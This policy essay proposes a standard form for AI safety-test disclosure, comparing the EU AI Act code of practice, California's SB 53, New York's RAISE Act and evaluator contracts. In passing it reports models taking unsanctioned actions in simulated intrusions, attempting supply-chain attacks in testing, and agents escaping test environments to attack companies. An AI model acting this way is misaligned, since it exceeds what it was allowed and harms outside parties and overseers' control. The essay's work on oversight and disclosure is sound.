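*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, describes filing plans in advance as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Its researchers showed that the practice is feasible by registering their own plan and reporting every departure from it. They also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. A plan should therefore specify how evaluators will score a test as well as which domains they will cover.

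The COMPare team spent much of its time matching outcomes that authors had described in different words. A register of AI test plans could avoid some of this work if the plans used the same rows as the template, because a reader could then compare each plan with the completed template in minutes. For the invented chatbot, the plan might read "manipulation: study of 400 volunteers, threshold 20% giving up a true belief, to finish by March". An entry of "not tested" in April would then need an explanation.

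There should also be only one plan. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, one in each of two registers and one in a protocol. A researcher with several lists can point to whichever one fits the results. An AI developer could do the same if it had different lists in its safety policy, its contract with an evaluator and a public register.

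If a plan contains details that would help an attacker, the developer could file it confidentially with an outside body, which would record the date and publish the list of domains when the model report came out.

The hardest problem is deciding when a test begins. A clinical trial clearly starts when its first participant enrols, and researchers have no results before then. But an AI developer can try a manipulation test on an unfinished model, see an alarming score and leave the test out of the plan, which would then still match the report. To limit this, developers could file the plan before training ends and answer a question on the form about informal tests, but reviewers could verify that answer only by checking access logs.

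### When two organizations report on the same model

The easiest second record for outsiders to read is a report by another evaluator, but such reports are uncommon. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such differences can come from prompts or settings rather than dishonesty, but nobody can look for them when there is only one report.

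The reports on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show another limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many subjects, including self-harm, the safety of users under 18, attempts to bypass the model's refusals, alignment and cyberattack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by the security company Irregular, covers only three suites of cyber tasks, which include attacks on current off-the-shelf software with no planted weakness.

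Irregular specialises in security, so its report could only contradict a false entry about cyberattack. If OpenAI had run a study on another subject and written "not tested", Irregular's report would give readers no sign that the entry was false.

Other outside testing has had a similar focus. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier OpenAI model on simulated network attacks and tested its safeguards against misuse. The model completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network in two of ten attempts. These examples are too few to prove a general pattern, but a developer that lied about cyber tests would probably be more likely to be contradicted than one that lied about manipulation tests.

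A company's own documents can also be checked against one another. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out unfavourable findings by independent evaluators. Socket could make this criticism because OpenAI had described those evaluations in the system card.

The card also has a dated change log. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. According to a 9 September entry, the company had removed a chart to reduce confusion. The log shows that the chart existed, but readers need a saved copy of the old card to see what it contained. Developers should keep earlier versions of a completed template for the same reason, especially if an entry changes from "result" to "not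 tested".

### How a false "not tested" could come to light

Outside evaluators might also fill in the form, and they could lie too. Suppose the outside firm in the invented case studied manipulation in March with 400 volunteers, 160 of whom gave up a true belief. Its contract lets the developer block publication, and the developer does so. The honest entry would be "withheld", but the firm writes "not tested" because it wants more work from this client.

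A plan filed in February would reveal the problem soonest, because anyone could see that the firm had intended to run the study and ask what happened to it. The firm might answer that it ran out of time. The developer's access log would disprove this by showing hundreds of long conversations from the firm's account in March, but the developer blocked the study and does not want to publish the log.

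The developer might still reveal the study by accident if its safety staff mention "external testing for manipulation" in the model report without knowing what the firm wrote on its form. Developers sometimes publish accounts of an outside evaluator's work. For example, OpenAI has described tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to break into a simulated network.

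Another evaluator could repeat the study and find that the model is manipulative. That would expose the danger, which matters more than exposing the lie, but it would not show that the first firm already knew. The 400 volunteers know there was a study, though they may not know which model they talked to. Inspectors who read the firm's working papers could also uncover the lie, as could employees with legal protection for reporting wrongdoing.

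The lie could easily stay hidden if the firm had filed no plan. The two organizations holding the log and the results would both prefer not to disclose them. The model report would not mention the study, no other evaluator would have tested for manipulation, and the volunteers would have no reason to read the form.

The number of records therefore matters less than who controls them. If three independent records each had a 20% chance of exposing the lie, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the developer controlled all three and made one decision about whether to release them, the chance would stay at 20%.

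Whether the developer has reason to contradict a false "not tested" entry also depends on what the entry hides. If the firm wrote it to avoid embarrassment over a botched study with a reassuring result, the developer would have a good reason to contradict it. If the result was alarming, both would have the same reason to keep quiet. A plan held by somebody else is therefore most valuable when the developer and the firm would least like to file one.

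## Laws, codes and contracts that could require the statements

Developers and evaluators with something to hide will not voluntarily use a template that exposes it, so a law or contract has to require the template. The European Union's rules come closest to doing this, because they require developers of the most advanced models to assess four named risks and report on them to a regulator, although the public may see only a summary. American state laws emphasize public reports more but leave much of the choice of tests to the developer. Few of these rules bind outside evaluators, and what those evaluators can publish depends largely on their contracts.

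### Four risks that Europe always requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The list does not include any particular danger, such as biological weapons.

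The named dangers appear in a code of practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

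The text of that chapter is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Those that sign must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
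- Cyber offence: the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The hypothetical developer's study of 400 volunteers would be evidence on manipulation, so a signatory with such a study could not leave manipulation out of its report the way the developer did in its two-page one.

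The code has no separate heading for automated AI research. It mentions models that create or improve other models as one possible source of loss of control. A developer could therefore fill in the loss-of-control heading with a test of whether the model resists being shut down, even if no one has tested the model's ability to do AI research.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples such as major accidents, damage to mental health and concentration of power. Each developer decides which of these risks its model poses and describes how it decided. The code does not explicitly require a reason for every risk that the developer considered and dropped, so a developer could still leave out a risk other than the four fixed ones without explaining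 why.

### What the regulator receives

A developer must run evaluations for each of the four risks and any others it identifies, work out how each harm might come about, and estimate its probability and severity. In this respect the code is stricter than the template. A developer that wrote "not tested" beside manipulation would usually be admitting that it had not followed the code. It doesn't have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that still hold, but it can't avoid a bad result by never testing for the risk.

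The developer sends its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a model report. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compares the scores with human performance where it can. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the developer from picking the most reassuring samples. The public reports that Reed and colleagues graded gave no sample benchmark questions.

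The report must also explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. If the AI Office later learns that one of those conditions has occurred, it can ask why the model is still on sale.

Developers normally have to involve independent outside evaluators as well. The code makes an exception if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. A developer that used no outside evaluator has to show which exception applies. This is a compulsory negative statement about who ran the tests, not about which risks they covered.

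The AI Office also learns what access the evaluators had. The developer can describe this itself or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reports would be useful in a case like the invented example, where the developer refused to give the outside firm more time. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which the AI Office could compare with the time the firm was given.

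A developer may redact the version it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. For its most capable models, the developer must usually update the report at least every six months, with a version number and a log of changes.

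One weakness is the word "relevant". Suppose a developer runs two studies of manipulation and decides that the alarming one was badly designed. The developer could leave that study out of the report as irrelevant, whereas the template would require an entry of "withheld". The AI Office has some protection, because developers must keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations they ran under the code for at least ten years and supply them on request. But the AI Office has to think to ask for them, and a developer might argue that an informal test on an unfinished model was never part of the process.

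### What the public receives

The code requires developers to publish only a summary of the model report, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks." The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one that meets the code's criteria.

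Under these rules, the hypothetical developer might publish "We assessed all four specified risks and judged each acceptable." The AI Office would know that four in ten volunteers gave up a true belief. Readers would know that the developer had considered manipulation, which is more than they learned from the original report, but not that a study existed or what it found.

The code also does not require developers to mark what they have removed from the summary. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe redactions, but only in documents the law covers. Combining the European list of risks with the Californian duty to describe redactions would come close to the template. It would require little new testing, since signatories already have to collect the material for the AI Office.

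### The forms that already exist

The Commission has published forms for other parts of the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Model Documentation Form covers facts such as a model's name, licence, architecture, training data and energy use. The form describes how a developer built the model and what it is for, but has no section for results from tests for dangerous abilities.

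MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in November 2025 that the Commission had published a template for serious incidents involving the most advanced models. Under the code, a developer's incident report must state when the incident started and ended, who suffered harm and what led to it, among other facts. If the developer does not yet have some of this information, it must say so in the report. It therefore cannot leave an item blank when reporting an incident, but there is no equally clear rule about tests.

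There appears to be no official form for model reports. The Commission's page on the code has the documentation form but nothing similar for the safety chapter, so developers can arrange their reports as they like. The AI Office could probably publish a suggested form without a new law, as the Commission did for incidents.

The Commission is also drafting a template that some organizations using AI will have to complete, assessing how certain high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Once the template is final, these organizations must use it and send the results to a regulator. The duty applies from December 2027. The Commission has asked for comments and invited organizations to try the draft, which is a good way to find questions that people interpret differently.

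### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

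The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq notes that a developer can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as a false one. A company that left a test out of an answer that looked complete would therefore be taking a legal risk.

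In November, the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as acknowledging that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also believed that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which would limit what a reporting form could make them disclose.

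Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. A case could test how far the rules reach. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

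The dispute also matters for reports on tests, because a model report is due when a developer puts a model on the market. A developer that gets an alarming result and then decides to use the model only internally may not have to send the AI Office a report on it.

These cases concern accidents and provide little evidence of how the Commission would treat a model report that skipped manipulation. The Commission might also struggle to notice a false statement in a report. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

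### State laws in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in their usual system cards.

The law requires the developer to summarise the assessments it carries out under its own safety framework, which it must also publish. This gives the developer considerable control over which tests it must summarise. If its framework does not require a network attack test, its report does not have to mention that nobody ran one. The duty to describe outsiders' involvement is stricter, because a developer that involved no outsiders has to make that clear.

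SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, which limits how narrow a framework can reasonably be. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

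California's list is narrower than the European one. It omits manipulation of public opinion and help for a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack. But California covers some models that never reach the market. Large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban has little effect on a developer that says nothing. If the developer had to fill in a template, a false entry of "not tested" for biological weapons would be a specific statement that the state's attorney general could challenge. The ban might not cover a false entry on manipulation, which is outside the definition of catastrophic risk, but other laws on deceiving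 customers or investors could still apply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law, so a developer can probably use much the same report for both. The act also creates a state office to oversee developers. Neither state has a standard form that requires an entry for every risk domain.

Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory audits. An auditor with access to a developer's records can find an unreported test much more easily than the public can. But auditors generally check whether a company has done what the law or its own policy requires. If neither requires an entry on manipulation, an auditor could approve a report that does not mention it.

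Two Californian bills show how lawmakers might create and supervise such auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Those bodies could have required a completed template for certification, though developers might have looked for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, as drafted the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. An auditor who made a false entry could then have faced consequences, as could the client.

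Federal action could weaken or replace the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The next Congress may take a different view. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of the two companies separately called for stricter safety rules in late November. These general calls do not show that either company would support a compulsory public entry for each risk.

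### How the rules compare

The last row of the table is a proposal, in which a developer and an outside evaluator attach the template to their contract.

| Rule | Who is bound | Risks listed | Must "not tested" be stated? | Who reads it | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, model report | Signatories with the most advanced models | Four fixed risks, plus others the developer identifies | No set entry, but each risk must be evaluated | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act |
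| EU code, public summary | The same companies | No separate list | No | The public | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers | Catastrophic risks: mass-casualty weapons, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, loss of control | No, but outsiders' involvement must be described | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | Close to California's | No | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
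| Contract with the template attached | Developer and evaluator | The list in the contract | Yes | The public | Damages and lost business |

The difference in fines is large enough to affect a developer's decision. In the earlier example, deterring a false entry worth $10 million with a 5% chance of discovery required a penalty above $200 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the developer would come out $9 million ahead even if discovery were certain.

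If euros and dollars are treated as equal, the maximum European fine of 3% of turnover reaches 200 million when turnover is about 6.7 billion. The largest developers could therefore face a fine big enough to deter the lie, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face at most €30 million. Regulators may impose much less than the maximum. A developer also risks losing customers and staff.

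### Agreeing on the form before the test

SB 53's ban on false statements covers developers, so it would not apply to the hypothetical outside firm that wrote "not tested" to please its client. Evaluators' contracts and any professional standards they follow mostly determine what they can publish.

The EU code gives independent evaluators some protection. Developers must give them access to models after release and may not retaliate against them for publishing findings. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing private data and following the developer's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

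The code is less helpful for tests before release. A developer must attach outside evaluators' reports to its model report, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If the contract includes a veto over publication, the public may never see the evaluator's findings.

The timing of the two sides' agreement on what to publish therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that publishing a good result on manipulation is worth $10 million to a developer and publishing a bad one costs it $30 million. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance of a good result. If it agrees in advance to publish the result either way, it can expect to gain 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $30 million, or $2 million, so it has a reason to sign.

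Before the test, the developer would have accepted publication. If the two sides leave the question until the test is over and the result is bad, publication will cost the developer $30 million, and it will refuse. By then the evaluator has done the work and may be hoping for another contract, so it is in a weak position to insist.

The developer would still prefer a contract with a veto, which lets it publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Such a contract is worth 0.8 × $10 million, or $8 million, to the developer, instead of $2 million. If one evaluator insists on fixed terms and another allows a veto, the developer will be tempted to hire the second. Evaluators are in a much stronger position if they all insist on the same terms.

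A shared professional standard could help them do this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organizations, has published one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. SecureBio, the organization behind the virology test described earlier, has also published principles. An evaluator can cite such a document when a client asks for a veto, but adopting one is voluntary, and a firm that hasn't done so can still accept the work.

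The forum's standard mainly covers the conditions under which evaluators work. The forum could extend it with a list of risk domains and a rule that members publish an entry for each. Government AI institutes could do the same in their guidance, but private evaluators would be free to ignore it.

A contract with the template attached should let the evaluator choose the entry in each row and let the developer ask it to remove hazardous or confidential details. It should set a time limit, like the code's 30 business days, to prevent endless review. It should also state what happens if the developer withdraws, since companies could leave METR's exercise silently until they had approved the release of their information. Under a fixed form, after a withdrawal, the evaluator would publish "withheld" for any test with a result and "not tested" for the others, and give the withdrawal as the reason.

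Some developers will refuse such terms. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million from publishing a good result and lose $30 million from publishing a bad one. If it privately puts the chance of a bad result at 40%, it can expect to lose $6 million by agreeing to publish (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6). A refusal is a mild warning sign because it may mean the developer expects a bad result, which is another reason for evaluators to record requests for access that were not granted.

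### Burden, rigidity and legal risk

Developers can object that they already write long reports in a hurry and will soon face several overlapping sets of rules. The form is a small part of the work of an evaluation. If it had 20 rows and each took two hours to fill in and check, it would take 40 hours, compared with about 480 hours for a team of three working 20 business days on one evaluation.

The burden becomes much heavier if the form leads to new tests. Signatories of the EU code must already test for the four fixed risks. Other developers could answer "not tested" and give a reason. Lawmakers can also limit duplication by accepting the same document for several purposes. California accepts an ordinary system card, and the EU code lets developers refer to information they have already given the AI Office. Smaller companies that sign the code can give less detail in their model reports.

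Regulators also need staff to read the forms. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They worried that the office's staff had too many urgent deadlines to follow developments in the field. If the forms were public, journalists, customers and researchers could also look for odd entries, which would reduce the regulator's workload.

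A more serious problem is that a law can take years to amend, while a list of risks can become outdated in months. The AI Act has already run into this problem with its threshold for systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The same experts warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models instead of a handful, and asked the Commission to update it.

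They also recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Because two years is a long time in AI, the law could instead require the entries and leave a public body to update the list. This would give that body considerable power, so it should consult developers and outside experts before adding a row, except in an emergency.

A fixed form can also encourage developers to neglect risks it doesn't list. The European approach reduces this danger by combining fixed risks with a duty to search for others. That duty is harder to enforce than a fixed row, because a regulator can easily see when a row is missing, but whether a developer searched hard enough is open to argument.

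Developers' lawyers probably worry most about legal exposure. If a model helps someone cause harm, a statement about that risk could help the victim's case in ways that omitting it would not. The victim could use a "not tested" entry as evidence that the developer was careless, and a "withheld" entry would show the victim's lawyers which document to demand.

Leaving a risk domain out of a report can also create legal risk. A court can order a developer to hand over internal records, and if they show that the developer knew about a danger and did not mention it, it may look worse than one that openly declared a gap. An honest entry also warns customers, which makes it harder for them to claim that the developer misled them.

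Lawmakers could reduce the remaining risk without giving developers immunity. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a similar sentence could cover "not tested" entries. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect a developer that overlooked a small test that another team ran. Neither rule should protect a developer from liability for releasing a dangerous model.

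In the United States, a developer might also argue that a compulsory form violates its freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that part of a California law on social media was probably unconstitutional. The law required companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the court treated this as forcing them to express opinions on controversial topics.

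Courts give governments more freedom to require plain facts about a product than to require opinions. Whether anyone tested if a model can help with biological weapons is a plain fact, and so is the score. A required statement about whether the model is "manipulative", or how much manipulation is too much, would be easier to challenge in court. An American template would therefore be easier to defend if it asked what the developer tested, what it found and what it has withheld, and let the developer decide whether to add an opinion about the danger.
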